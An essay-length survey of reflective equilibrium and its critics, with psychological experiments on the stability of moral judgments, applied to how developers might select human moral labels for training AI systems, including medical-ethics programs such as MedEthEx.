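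How far the revision goes depends on what the person considers. Rawls describes two possibilities, which philosophers now call narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person considers only principles that already roughly match their judgments and corrects small inconsistencies. A prejudiced resident might notice that she condemned one landlady for refusing a hill family in winter and excused another for doing so in summer, and adopt a rule that excuses both. In the wide kind, she considers every principle she could plausibly adopt, with all the philosophical arguments for each, and her outlook may change completely. Rawls says moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind. He doubts anyone can reach it, and settles for comparing his own theory with a few traditional ones. He also leaves open whether two people, or even one person starting twice, would reach the same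 equilibrium.

In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), the American philosopher Norman Daniels argued against the common view that a moral theory consists of judgments and the principles that account for them. With only those two parts, the principles get all their support from the judgments, so a philosopher can't justify anything without claiming some special authority for the judgments. Daniels added a third part, which he called background theories. These include psychology, social theory and accounts of what a person is or what morality is for. A person is in wide reflective equilibrium when their judgments, principles and background theories all support one another.

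A background theory is no help if it only repeats the judgments it is supposed to check. Suppose a resident defends a landlord's right to keep out troublesome peoples by citing a theory that hill people are troublesome by character. If she bases the theory only on her own judgments about who was to blame in various quarrels, it adds no support. Daniels therefore required background theories to support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgments that the principle fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains the rule by dividing judgments into those that support the principles and those that support the background theories, and allowing no judgment to do both. Court records of who started the quarrels would meet this requirement, though they might well count against her theory.

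Daniels compared moral principles to scientific generalisations, which can fit every observation so far by accident. Scientists distinguish an accidental generalisation from a law partly by asking whether it fits the rest of what they know. Some critics replied that philosophers could detect an accidental fit just by testing the principle on more cases. That works if people's verdicts on the new cases conflict with the principle. But if the same prejudiced people judge the new cases, a principle that fits their prejudice will pass every time, and only evidence other than their verdicts will count against it.

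Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, sees a similar structure in the way companies train language models. Developers filter human feedback, write down principles, test the result and repeat. In Constitutional AI, however, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and Brophy points out that this process changes the model but not the list. A developer can write a new list for the next model, but Rawls and Daniels want the difficult cases themselves to be able to force a change in the principles.

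### Hare, Singer and Brandt on prejudice in good order

R. M. Hare, reviewing Rawls's book in 1973, and Peter Singer, writing about its method in 1974, objected that Rawls was only organising opinions. *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* (O'Neil, 1976) reports that both accused him of subjectivism, which here means making moral truth depend on what people happen to think. Hare also objected that Rawls relied on intuitions, and Singer that his method led to relativism, since societies with different convictions would end up with different principles. Singer suggested that we might as well make the opposite assumption to Rawls's and suspect that our particular moral judgments come from abandoned religions, warped ideas about sex, or customs that once helped some group to survive.

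Richard Brandt's version, from 1979, distinguishes how strongly a person believes something from how much it deserves belief. Making beliefs fit together improves them only if some of them deserved belief to begin with. A novel's plot can fit together as well as a detective's theory, but only the theory gains support that way, because it fits the reports of witnesses who were there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Brandt's complaint that, for moral beliefs, "no reason has been offered" for thinking that confidence is a sign of credibility. Confidence is one of the few conditions Rawls kept, so the objection applies to the filtering of judgments as well as to the later step of making them fit together.

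O'Neil had answered Hare and Singer three years earlier. He says Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges agree on, not on intuitions as such. Like Rawls in 1951, he thinks ethics needs only a rational procedure to be objective. He also holds that any moral argument has to appeal to a consensus somewhere. If competent judges in different societies turned out to have nothing in common, a different set of judgments might be equally valid for each society. O'Neil thinks this is unlikely but is willing to accept the consequence.

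Hare thought the evidence was already against agreement. In a conversation with Bryan Magee, published as *Dialogue with R. M. Hare* (1978), he remarked that Rawls and Robert Nozick worked at the same university and had similar backgrounds, yet wrote books on justice with sharply opposed politics. This doesn't refute O'Neil, because two professors who disagree about taxation may still agree about much else. A bigger weakness of O'Neil's reply is that it brings back the agreement condition from 1951. Agreement answers relativism but not the charge of shared prejudice, since the residents of the second town also agree with one another.

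Daniels could give a better answer, because wide reflective equilibrium leaves every judgment open to revision. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the fixed points are beliefs that people start out accepting strongly. They need no special credentials, because people can still revise them. Daniels also questioned Brandt's comparison with observation. We trust what we see partly because we have a theory of how eyes work, but people trusted their eyes long before they had that theory. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of moral judgment, but that doesn't show that moral judgments are worthless.

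T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard colleague of Rawls, later emphasized the process. Drawing on him, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Brandt's objection applies mostly to the narrow kind of equilibrium, in which reflection changes very little. Someone who has compared many principles and arguments, and fitted the result to everything else they believe, usually has a more credible view than someone who has done none of this. This reply seems right, and it shows that the method need not preserve a prejudice. It also gives good reason to expect that prejudices based on false beliefs will often disappear. But it gives no such assurance about a resident who has read all the records, knows the psychology of prejudice, and still thinks hill people should live elsewhere.

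The critics' own methods may also fail to correct the same resident's prejudice. Hare held that to call an act wrong is to condemn every similar act, including one done to the speaker. The landlady would have to accept being turned away herself if she had been born in the hills. Most people would not accept that, but Hare admitted that a true fanatic might. *Non-Foundationalism, Holism and Considered Moral Judgements*, a defence of Rawls, traces Hare's disagreement with Rawls to an assumption that we can fix what moral words mean separately from how we apply them. Someone who doubts that we can do this has less reason to prefer Hare's method. Brandt proposed exposing people's desires to vivid and repeated reminders of the relevant facts, and trusting the desires that survived. This would challenge prejudice more than quiet reflection would, but a dislike that doesn't depend on any factual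 belief could survive it too.

Other philosophers think the problem lies in filtering the judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person on the far right who feels slightly drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in that feeling. The confidence condition excludes the judgments that might have led this person to better views. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues for dropping the condition, because many tentative judgments can outweigh one firm conviction, and nobody can rule this out beforehand. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, reject the pre-selection of judgments altogether.

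The advice suits someone who will go on to reflect on the judgments much better than it suits a developer, because ordinary training has no later stage in which anyone tests a bad label against arguments. A developer who collects each annotator's confidence can compromise by keeping hesitant labels in the data, marked as hesitant. A cluster of hesitant labels on one kind of case may be the first sign that a consensus is weaker than it looks.

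### Evolved reactions and a monstrous conviction

Singer returned to the subject in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), using evidence from psychology to argue that many moral intuitions come from heuristics, or mental rules of thumb. If so, conflict with those intuitions is a weak objection to a theory, and reflective equilibrium is the wrong way to test theories. His best-known example, from another paper of that year, compares two ways of saving five people from a runaway trolley. Most people would switch it to a side track where it kills one person, but would not push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Brain scans had shown more activity in areas associated with emotion when people thought about cases like the footbridge. Singer's explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is that our ancestors could always kill by pushing, whereas killing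 with a railway switch is too recent for us to have evolved any feeling about it. He thinks that difference has no moral importance.

Neither of Rawls's lists would exclude a reaction of this kind, because calm, confident and disinterested people have the same evolutionary history as everyone else. If the reaction is an error, nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

Defenders have two answers, which the encyclopedia credits to Folke Tersman. They can redefine considered judgments to exclude those that evolution has distorted, or they can include them and use Singer's theory as a background theory for revising them. Singer's argument seems to need something like reflective equilibrium. The science may explain why people dislike pushing, but the claim that pushing and switching are morally alike is itself a moral judgment, and presumably a considered one.

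Singer complained that a method which can absorb any criticism in this way is "close to vacuous". Scanlon concedes most of this. In his view, the method lets judgments and principles of every kind compete on equal terms, and rules out only accepting or rejecting some class of them in advance. This reasonably describes how philosophers argue, but it gives a developer very little help in deciding which labels to keep, since the only test is whether a label survives all the arguments.

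Sharon Street extended the evolutionary argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Singer doubted some verdicts but trusted others, which he thought came from reason. Street argued that evolution has influenced all our values, directly or indirectly, including those we use to criticise the rest. Moral realists must then explain how this influence relates to the moral facts. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to be close to the truth. If realists claim that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral facts, a simpler biological explanation is that caring for one's children leaves more descendants whether or not it is good. Reflection does not solve the problem, because it tests some values against others that have the same history.

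Street concluded that realism is false, not that all moral judgment is worthless. She held that what is right for a person depends on what follows from that person's own values. On that view, reflective equilibrium is the right method, because there is no moral truth beyond our values for it to miss. Realists such as David Enoch have replied that evolution made us value survival and survival is in fact good, so it is no coincidence that our values are roughly correct. This reply relies on a moral judgment to defend moral judgments, which Street regards as circular and Enoch as unavoidable. The dispute makes little difference to whether training data should be filtered for considered judgments. If error means a verdict that people would take back, Street's argument does not cast doubt on considered judgments, and if it means getting an independent truth wrong, the argument casts doubt on every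 human label equally.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath addressed the filter more directly in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine a person who judges that killing people at random is morally required, and who is not frightened, upset or hesitant and has nothing to gain. The judgment counts as considered under the 1971 conditions, and a person who holds it firmly enough could find principles to match. Kelly and McGrath think the remedy is to start only with judgments that people are justified in holding.

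According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to decide in advance which moral judgments are justified, because doing so would require moral and epistemic standards that the method is meant to work out using all the available arguments. They add that a scientist immovably committed to creationism will also reach bad conclusions while appearing to follow scientific procedure, and nobody blames the procedure for that. Scanlon argues that we can agree someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without agreeing that they are justified in accepting the result. To settle that, we would have to examine where they started and how they reached the result, and judge whether they chose well.

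The would-be killer's conviction would have failed the 1951 conditions, because competent judges at other times and places don't share it. So the agreement condition protects against a monstrous conviction that only one person holds, but not against one that nearly everybody holds.

### A calm disapprover in 1958

Only 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black and white people when Gallup first asked, in 1958. Many of those who disapproved were presumably angry, frightened or badly informed. But suppose one of them was a retired schoolteacher, kind and well read, with no children who might marry and no property whose value might change. Her judgment was calm and confident, and she gained nothing from it, so it would meet the 1971 conditions.

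The 1951 conditions require more, beginning with a real case. In one famous case, Richard Loving, who was white, married Mildred Jeter, who was Black, in 1958, and a Virginia court convicted them for it the following January. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1967 and made such marriages legal nationwide. Someone could have asked the teacher whether the Lovings had done wrong.

Nobody would have punished her for saying yes, but she might have lost some friends by saying no. Rawls requires immunity whichever way a judge decides, so she ought to answer in private. Privacy would help only if she secretly approved, though, and she doesn't.

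The rule against personal gain would not exclude her either. It would exclude the Lovings, and a strict reading might exclude many of the people most likely to take their side. In 1968, Gallup found that 20% of adults approved of interracial marriage, with approval at 56% among non-white adults and 17% among white adults. If a developer had treated all non-white adults as interested parties because they stood to gain from an end to discrimination, approval in the data would have fallen from 20% to 17%, and a rule meant to remove bias would have added some.

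T. R. Edward's answer to this difficulty is that a person of colour can rely on verdicts about cases in which they have less at stake, such as that a university was wrong to fire a man for his tattoo when it had no bearing on his job. The principles that fit those verdicts will also forbid discrimination by skin colour. This ingenious argument might work on an employer. But the teacher could agree about the tattoo and reply that a marriage isn't a job, and somebody would then have to judge whether the cases are alike.

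She also feels certain, as the fifth condition requires. The ban on consciously applying principles might exclude the judgments of some of her allies. When the Lovings asked the Virginia trial judge to set aside their conviction, he refused in a 1965 opinion, reasoning that God had put the races on separate continents and so did not intend them to mix. He was bound by a statute, but this argument was his own. If he had reached his moral verdict by applying that doctrine, Rawls would exclude it. The teacher's verdict stays because she applies no doctrine and interracial marriage just seems wrong to her, although the trial judge's verdict at least contains a claim that someone could dispute.

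Whether a verdict meets the agreement condition depends on whom we ask. In the United States in 1958, her verdict was about as stable as a moral verdict can be. If we add the public of 2021, which approved almost unanimously, neither her verdict nor the opposite one meets the condition, just as neither would on a panel drawn from both towns. To keep the modern verdict, we would have to say that most people in 1958 were not competent to judge, and we can't say so merely because we think they were wrong.

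Many of them did change their minds. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved, the highest figure for any age group. In 2021, 91% of people aged 50 or over approved, and all of them had been at least 20 in 1991. Deaths and immigration are unlikely to account for such a large difference, so many people must have given up a view they had held as adults. That is some evidence of error, even if only verdicts people would take back count as errors. Gallup's figures don't show what changed their minds, which could have been argument, acquaintance, the law or a wish to fit in. A developer collecting labels in 1958 could not have waited to see whether people would change their minds.

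### Who chooses the sympathetic judges

That leaves the inquiry, where all sides are heard, and the requirement of sympathetic knowledge. If the teacher believes that the children of such marriages are born sickly, doctors can correct her at the inquiry. If she believes that the children will be unhappy because other people will treat them badly, she may be right, and the evidence would then support her. But her belief would be true because so many people share her disapproval.

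Next she meets the Lovings and has to imagine what their marriage means to them. If she can't, or has never tried, she is not a competent judge. If she does try, it may change her mind. But she may also report that she has imagined it as fully as she can, that she pities them, and that in their place she would hope for someone to stop her.

Somebody then has to decide whether she has really sympathised. Experiencing exclusion is not a sure sign that she has, since 44% of non-white adults in 1968 did not say they approved. In a random group of five non-white adults that year, a majority would have approved about 61% of the time, compared with about 4% for five white adults. That is much better, but still far from reliable. Rawls would not allow judges to be selected this way anyway, because he forbids using race as a qualification.

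In a fairer test, the teacher would describe what the Lovings want and why, and the Lovings would say whether she had it right. This would avoid circularity because they could answer without knowing her verdict. It would also expose anyone who had not listened, though the teacher might pass and still disapprove.

The test also has to cover the Lovings' neighbours, who have feelings about the marriage too. One selector might require a good judge to enter into the neighbours' distaste and give it weight, while another might reject any judge who gave it weight. The two selectors will choose different panels and get different verdicts because they already disagree on a moral question about the Lovings' case. In 1958, nearly everyone available to act as a selector would not have approved of the marriage.

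## Experiments on expertise, reflection, information and personal stake, since 1976

Rawls's conditions rest partly on the psychological assumption that competent, calm and informed people with nothing to gain judge better than other people do. He ran no experiments to test it. Testing it is difficult because nobody has a list of correct moral judgments to check people's answers against. Many experimenters instead vary something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a story or its place in a series. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. By this measure, a condition helps if the verdicts of people who meet it change less.

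### Philosophers and a runaway boxcar

Professional philosophers look like good candidates for competent judges, since they train in argument and many spend years on moral cases. When psychologists found that the wording and order of cases sway ordinary people's moral verdicts, some philosophers replied that experts would resist such influences, an argument known as the expertise defence. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, notes that its supporters often draw an analogy with mathematics and physics, where the public's mistakes are no reason to distrust the professionals.

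Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the defence in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), using pairs of hypothetical cases, and found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. Their second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), used conditions more likely to reveal an effect of expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. All of them judged types of cases that most philosophers know well.

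One was a version of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under Program A. A similar story about a nuclear accident gave similar results, and the researchers combined the two sets. The table shows how many people chose the risky program in the first such story they read.

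| | Wording about people who will die | Wording about people who will be saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

Because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, the 47-point gap suggests that at least 47% of the philosophers would have chosen differently with the other wording. The true share may be higher, because anyone the wording pushed the opposite way would reduce the gap. The gap among the other academics was 40 points, and chance could easily explain the 7-point difference.

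David Mandel has argued that such choices may be reasonable. People could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the safe program look better, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, which makes it look worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second story people read, but choices there moved closer to an even split. They also expect philosophers who know the problem to understand that the numbers are exact.

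The clearest order effects came from versions of the trolley cases that Singer discussed, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when participants read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it after Push or Drop.

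Among the ethics specialists, 26% gave the two acts the same rating if they read Switch first, and 56% did if they read it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The order effect was larger in this sample of specialists, but the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference between the groups could be chance. Still, specialising in ethics had not eliminated the effect. Philosophers who knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected by the order.

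An unstable verdict matters more if people build a principle on it. Participants in both studies also said whether killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers call the view that it is worse the doctrine of double effect. In 2012, 62% of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order supported the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other. The difference didn't recur in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, so the evidence that order distorts principles as well as verdicts is mixed. If order does distort principles, then principles that fit a philosopher's verdicts perfectly, as Rawls's explication must, may partly reflect which case the philosopher read first.

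### Fifteen seconds of reflection

Rawls wanted judges who think before they answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of their participants for "reflective, considered responses" and made them wait 15 seconds before answering each question. The researchers also asked them to think of arguments on both sides and of how they might respond if the same case were described differently, which is close to a warning about framing. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first boxcar story.

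The extra thought changed some verdicts. Among people with these instructions, 39% gave the two boxcar acts the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases and the wording of the disease problem swayed both groups about equally. We also cannot tell whether the reflective verdicts were better. Singer, who thinks pushing and switching are morally alike, would presumably say reflection had led people the wrong way.

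Fifteen seconds is very short compared with the weeks Rawls allowed a judge. In *On Second Thought* (2021), Kneer, Colaço and colleagues used stronger prompts to reflect. In five experiments with just over 1,800 people, they made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds, promised others double pay for the right answer, told others they would have to explain themselves, and gave others a mathematical puzzle first to start them thinking analytically. Of 18 comparisons with people who received no such treatment, only two showed any sign of a change, both away from the answer most philosophers accept.

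The cases were not about morality. In one, Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago, and participants say whether she knows the time. The results therefore don't transfer directly to ethics, though they make it less likely that a pause improves judgment in general. Kneer and colleagues also set aside more demanding kinds of reflection, such as a conversation in which a questioner varies the examples and draws out what each answer implies. Such a conversation is closer to the free discussion Rawls had in mind for testing principles, and it might work better.

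Waiting may not make people think. In an online experiment with 1,748 people, instructions to think for at least 20 seconds did not improve scores on four trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. Nearly half the people given those instructions answered at least one question early. Scores improved among people who had to write a sentence justifying each answer, and among people who had just had brief training on three common mistakes. Several studies of the disease problem also found that asking for a justification weakens the framing effect, though others cast doubt on this.

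A box where annotators write their reasons would therefore probably be more useful to a developer collecting labels than a timer. But an annotator who must defend each verdict may start consciously applying a principle to produce it, and Rawls's 1951 conditions exclude such verdicts. Asking for reasons can also make judgment worse when people already want a particular answer. For example, a resident of the second town who is prejudiced against hill people could easily write a sentence about why they make bad neighbours.

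Checking that people are paying attention and have understood the story is a much simpler precaution, and it removes a lot of noise. Kneer and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks where developers also buy labels. They discarded the answers of 626 people, about a quarter of all participants, mostly for failing an attention or comprehension check. Such a check would catch the first town's careless annotator.

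### In defence of the experts

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, argues that the 2012 study and others like it have not shown that philosophers' considered judgments are unreliable. Philosophers have met these cases many times, so we would expect them to repeat the answer they settled on long ago, whatever the order of the questions. Some did not, and Rini suggests that they may have exaggerated their qualifications, hurried through the survey without recognising the case, or never made up their minds and picked an answer only because the questionnaire required one. Their answers would then not be the kind of verdict a careful philosopher relies on.

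The result would count against the experts if their opinions change without their noticing. But people may be able to tell when an opinion is unstable. Rini cites a 2010 experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which the order of the cases affected non-philosophers less when they felt confident of their verdicts. If philosophers can also tell, they can leave out their unstable verdicts, as Rawls's certitude condition requires.

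Wright's result is good evidence that the certitude condition reduces order effects in the general public. The 2015 study makes it less likely that the condition does the same for philosophers, because those who claimed a stable opinion showed order effects at least as large as everyone else's. However, they were a fairly small group, so a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed, and claiming to hold a stable opinion in general isn't the same as being confident in a particular verdict. Rini recommends asking the same philosophers the same questions twice, with "not sure" among the answers. Researchers have since repeated questions about kidney allocation to members of the public in much the same way.

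Rini also notes that Rawls's 1951 ban on hypothetical cases would exclude every judgment about a boxcar scenario, though it would also exclude most moral labels.

Experts may also resist some biases and not others. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, varied whether a story was about "you" or someone else. In the story, a captain offers to spare a group of captives if a visitor shoots one of them. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% of those who imagined themselves as the visitor thought they had a duty to shoot, while 53% of those who read about a visitor called Jim thought he did. Among 62 philosophers the pattern reversed, with 36% thinking they had a duty to shoot and 9% thinking Jim did. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's but are not free of this bias.

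The groups were small, though, and the result may be a fluke. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for the same bias in a large online study and found no sign of it in ethicists or laypeople. They also tested four other biases. In one story, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to say that Carl should make the noise when the question was worded in terms of saving the swimmers rather than killing the fisherman. Ethicists' answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings.

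The ethicists also did better than laypeople on a version of the disease problem, although its wording still influenced them. Wiegmann and Horvath (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, an earlier version of the paper, therefore credit ethicists with an advantage on two of the five biases. But averaged over all five, the advantage was too small to rule out chance, and the researchers accept that the shark result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several biases at once. The disease result is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 study, in which philosophers did no better than other academics. This may be partly because Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople, so higher education in general, rather than ethics, could have made the difference.

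Horvath and Wiegmann think their results support at most a piecemeal defence, which would claim an advantage for experts only against particular biases in particular circumstances, and only after testing. They point out that experts in chess or mathematics far outperform the public, while the ethicists showed no comparable advantage. Critics of the expertise defence had predicted this on the grounds that philosophers rarely get the right kind of feedback. Misjudging a position can lose a chess player the game, but a philosopher gets no such signal after misjudging the landlady case. A developer who followed this reasoning would ignore degrees, test each candidate on reworded cases, and keep the people whose verdicts stay the same.

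### Facts about the death penalty

In the 1972 US Supreme Court case *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Thurgood Marshall thought that whether the death penalty was cruel and unusual depended partly on what people would think of it if they knew the facts. According to Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses*, researchers have drawn three testable claims from Marshall's opinion: people who know more about the death penalty support it less, learning about it turns people against it, and information does not change the views of people who support it for retribution.

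Vidmar and Sarat (1976) carried out an early test in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. Later researchers cite it as evidence that the public knows little about the death penalty and that informed people support it less than opinion polls suggest. Later results have been mixed. In *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991) confirmed that people generally knew little beforehand. Once informed, they opposed the death penalty in some tests but not in others, and information had little effect on those whose support rested on retribution. But in another study, of students who took a course on the death penalty, retributivists were no less likely than others to change their views. Researchers have not settled the question, and Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022) returned to it in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* as the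 fiftieth anniversary of *Furman* approached.

Marshall's exception for retributivists makes sense if the facts are about deterrence or cost. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die can accept that executions deter nobody and see no reason to change their mind. But Clarke, Lambert and Whitt point out in *Executing the Innocent* that other facts do bear on retribution. Courts sometimes sentence innocent people to death, and retributivists have as much reason as anyone to object, because innocent people don't deserve punishment. When they gave people information about wrongful death sentences, support for the death penalty fell across the whole scale of opinion. The researchers think many of these people were probably retributivists.

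If they are right, information changes a verdict when it bears on the judge's own reasons. For example, the couple's rent book bears on the reasons of a resident who thinks hill people don't pay their rent. Rawls required judges to know the facts of the case, and this result suggests first asking judges why they hold their view, so that the developer knows which facts to supply.

Somebody also has to choose which facts the judges receive. In another experiment, researchers gave 187 undergraduates information that was either all in favour of the death penalty or all against it. Students who had opposed it became less opposed, while students who had supported it did not change significantly. One-sided information can evidently move people towards the death penalty, although Marshall expected knowledge to turn them against it. A briefing written by the landladies of the second town would probably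 make the labels worse. Rawls's requirement that everyone concerned gets a hearing guards against this, provided the hill couple can speak for themselves.

### Judges with nothing to gain

The experimental case for excluding people with a personal stake is stronger. Konow (2008), in *The Moral High Ground*, took the idea from Adam Smith, who proposed in 1759 that we judge conduct as an informed and impartial spectator would. Konow asked people for moral judgments on real policy questions in areas such as health care, welfare and the environment. Some were spectators with nothing to gain or lose, and others were stakeholders with an interest in the answer. Konow also varied the information people received.

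The stakeholders' judgments were biased, unlike the spectators'. Relevant information reduced this bias enough that it was no longer statistically significant, and also brought people closer to agreement. Irrelevant information reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

If information generally has this effect, a developer may not need to exclude interested judges, and could instead make sure that all judges are well informed. That would help in a case like the Lovings', where excluding interested parties could have made the data worse. However, one set of policy questions is not enough to establish that the effect is general, and a bias too small to detect in an experiment may still exist.

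Having no stake can change what people think is fair. *Equity versus Equality* (2020) describes an experiment on dividing a reward, with participants in the United States and Japan. Third parties wanted shares in proportion to each person's contribution. People with a stake leaned more towards equal shares, especially when they were not anonymous. The usual reading is that the third parties' view is the fair one because they had nothing to gain. But an egalitarian could answer that people who have to live with a division, and face the others afterwards, notice something that outsiders miss.

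Removing the personal stake also leaves in place any leaning that spectators share. In a related experiment on repaying kindness and unkindness, people with money at stake punished more and rewarded less than spectators did, but spectators were also more willing to punish unkindness than to reward kindness. Comparing the groups shows how much harshness the stake added, but not whether the harshness they share is a mistake.

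Practice at being impartial does not seem to make people lastingly impartial, either. In a bargaining experiment, when people had a stake of their own, those who had served as arbitrators strayed further from an impartial division than those who had never arbitrated. So Rawls was probably right to require disinterest for each judgment rather than treat it as a permanent quality of the judge.

Konow grants that unrepresentative experiences and beliefs can taint the judgment of an otherwise objective person. Most residents of the second town would make good spectators in an experiment like Konow's but would still side with the landlady.

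### Errors that stay the same under every wording

Experiments on framing and order find a bias by changing one thing and looking for a difference, so they can't detect an error that stays the same throughout. Suppose a large group rates how bad an act is, and individual noise averages out. The group's average rating under presentation x is then

r(x) = t + s + b(x),

where t is the rating the act deserves, s is an error the group makes however the researchers present the case, and b(x) is the extra effect of that presentation. Comparing two presentations gives

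r(x₁) − r(x₂) = b(x₁) − b(x₂).

Both t and s have dropped out, so the result is the same whether the group's shared error is zero or enormous.

Researchers could write that the landlady "turned the couple away" or that she "kept the room for someone else", and could place her story first or last. Everyone in the second town would answer "not wrong" each time, while a few people in the first town would probably change their answers. A developer who selected annotators for consistency would therefore favor the second, prejudiced town.

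The boxcar results may contain a real example of the steadier verdict being the worse one. Reading order moved the average rating of Switch by a full point but the rating of Push by only 0.3, which makes people's verdicts on Push look more trustworthy. Singer suspects that the special horror people feel at pushing is left over from evolution and has no moral importance. If he is right, their verdicts on Push are worse than their verdicts on Switch.

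Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They accept that philosophers' moral intuitions could still be more reliable than other people's when no known bias is at work, but they see no clear way to show it. There is no generally accepted method of checking whether a moral claim is true, and most of the methods that philosophers favor rely on moral intuitions.

A researcher can expose some shared errors by varying the right detail, such as whether the couple come from the hills or the coast. But the residents of the second town would say this detail is important.

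People disagree in the same way about much smaller changes. One reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's shark story suggested that talk of killing might hint at a bad intention, which would make the wording at least slightly relevant. Push and Drop differ in whether the killer touches the victim, and participants rated Push 0.8 points worse. Whether that gap is a bias depends on the moral question of whether touching matters.

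In 1958, a researcher could have told half the participants about a white couple who married and the other half about an interracial couple like the Lovings. The two groups' verdicts would have differed enormously, but most readers of the results would probably not have seen a bias.

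## Ethicists' verdicts and corrected verdicts in medical AI, since 2005

Two groups of researchers have tried to get better moral labels for hospital decisions, where the options are few and similar cases recur. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson take their verdicts from professional ethicists. A team centred on Duke University asks ordinary people instead, and hopes to work out what they would say if they were better informed, less confused and less biased.

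### A rule learned from four patients

The Andersons' program MedEthEx (2005) deals with a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a doctor recommends and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more often there than in other areas.

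MedEthEx works from an ethicist's scores rather than the patient's story. The ethicist scores two options, accepting the patient's refusal and trying again to change the patient's mind, on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program then subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again, so a positive number favours trying again and a negative one favours accepting. It learned from four cases scored this way.

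| Patient | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
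| Refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because he is depressed | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

The autonomy score is −3 if the patient's refusal is fully autonomous and −2 if it isn't.

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that gives every right answer in the training cases and no wrong ones. It starts with a rule that recommends everything, then raises the minimum scores until the rule makes no wrong recommendations. To recommend trying again with the cancer patient but not with the religious patient, the program requires an autonomy score of at least −2. That requirement alone would also recommend trying again with the patient with the virus, so the program also requires a harm score of at least 1. The patient with the facial growth doesn't meet this second requirement, so the program accepts a score of at least 3 for doing good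 as an alternative.

Under this rule, the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. The dilemma allows only 18 combinations of scores, and the developers report that the rule also gives the correct verdict in the other 14.

No fixed set of positive weights could produce these answers. The weights on harm and good would together have to exceed the weight on autonomy for the cancer patient, but be less than three quarters of it for the religious patient. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as final, however much is at stake, and a weighted sum cannot represent that.

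Anderson and colleagues cite Rawls's 1951 article and say they follow him in moving back and forth between cases and principles, but they keep little of his filter. The answers they treated as correct came from a 1989 book by two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. They also explain the antibiotic verdict by the principle that patients should control what happens to their own bodies. If the ethicists reached the verdict by applying that principle, Rawls would have excluded it. Their use of the principle would also help explain why the program learned to treat a fully autonomous refusal as final.

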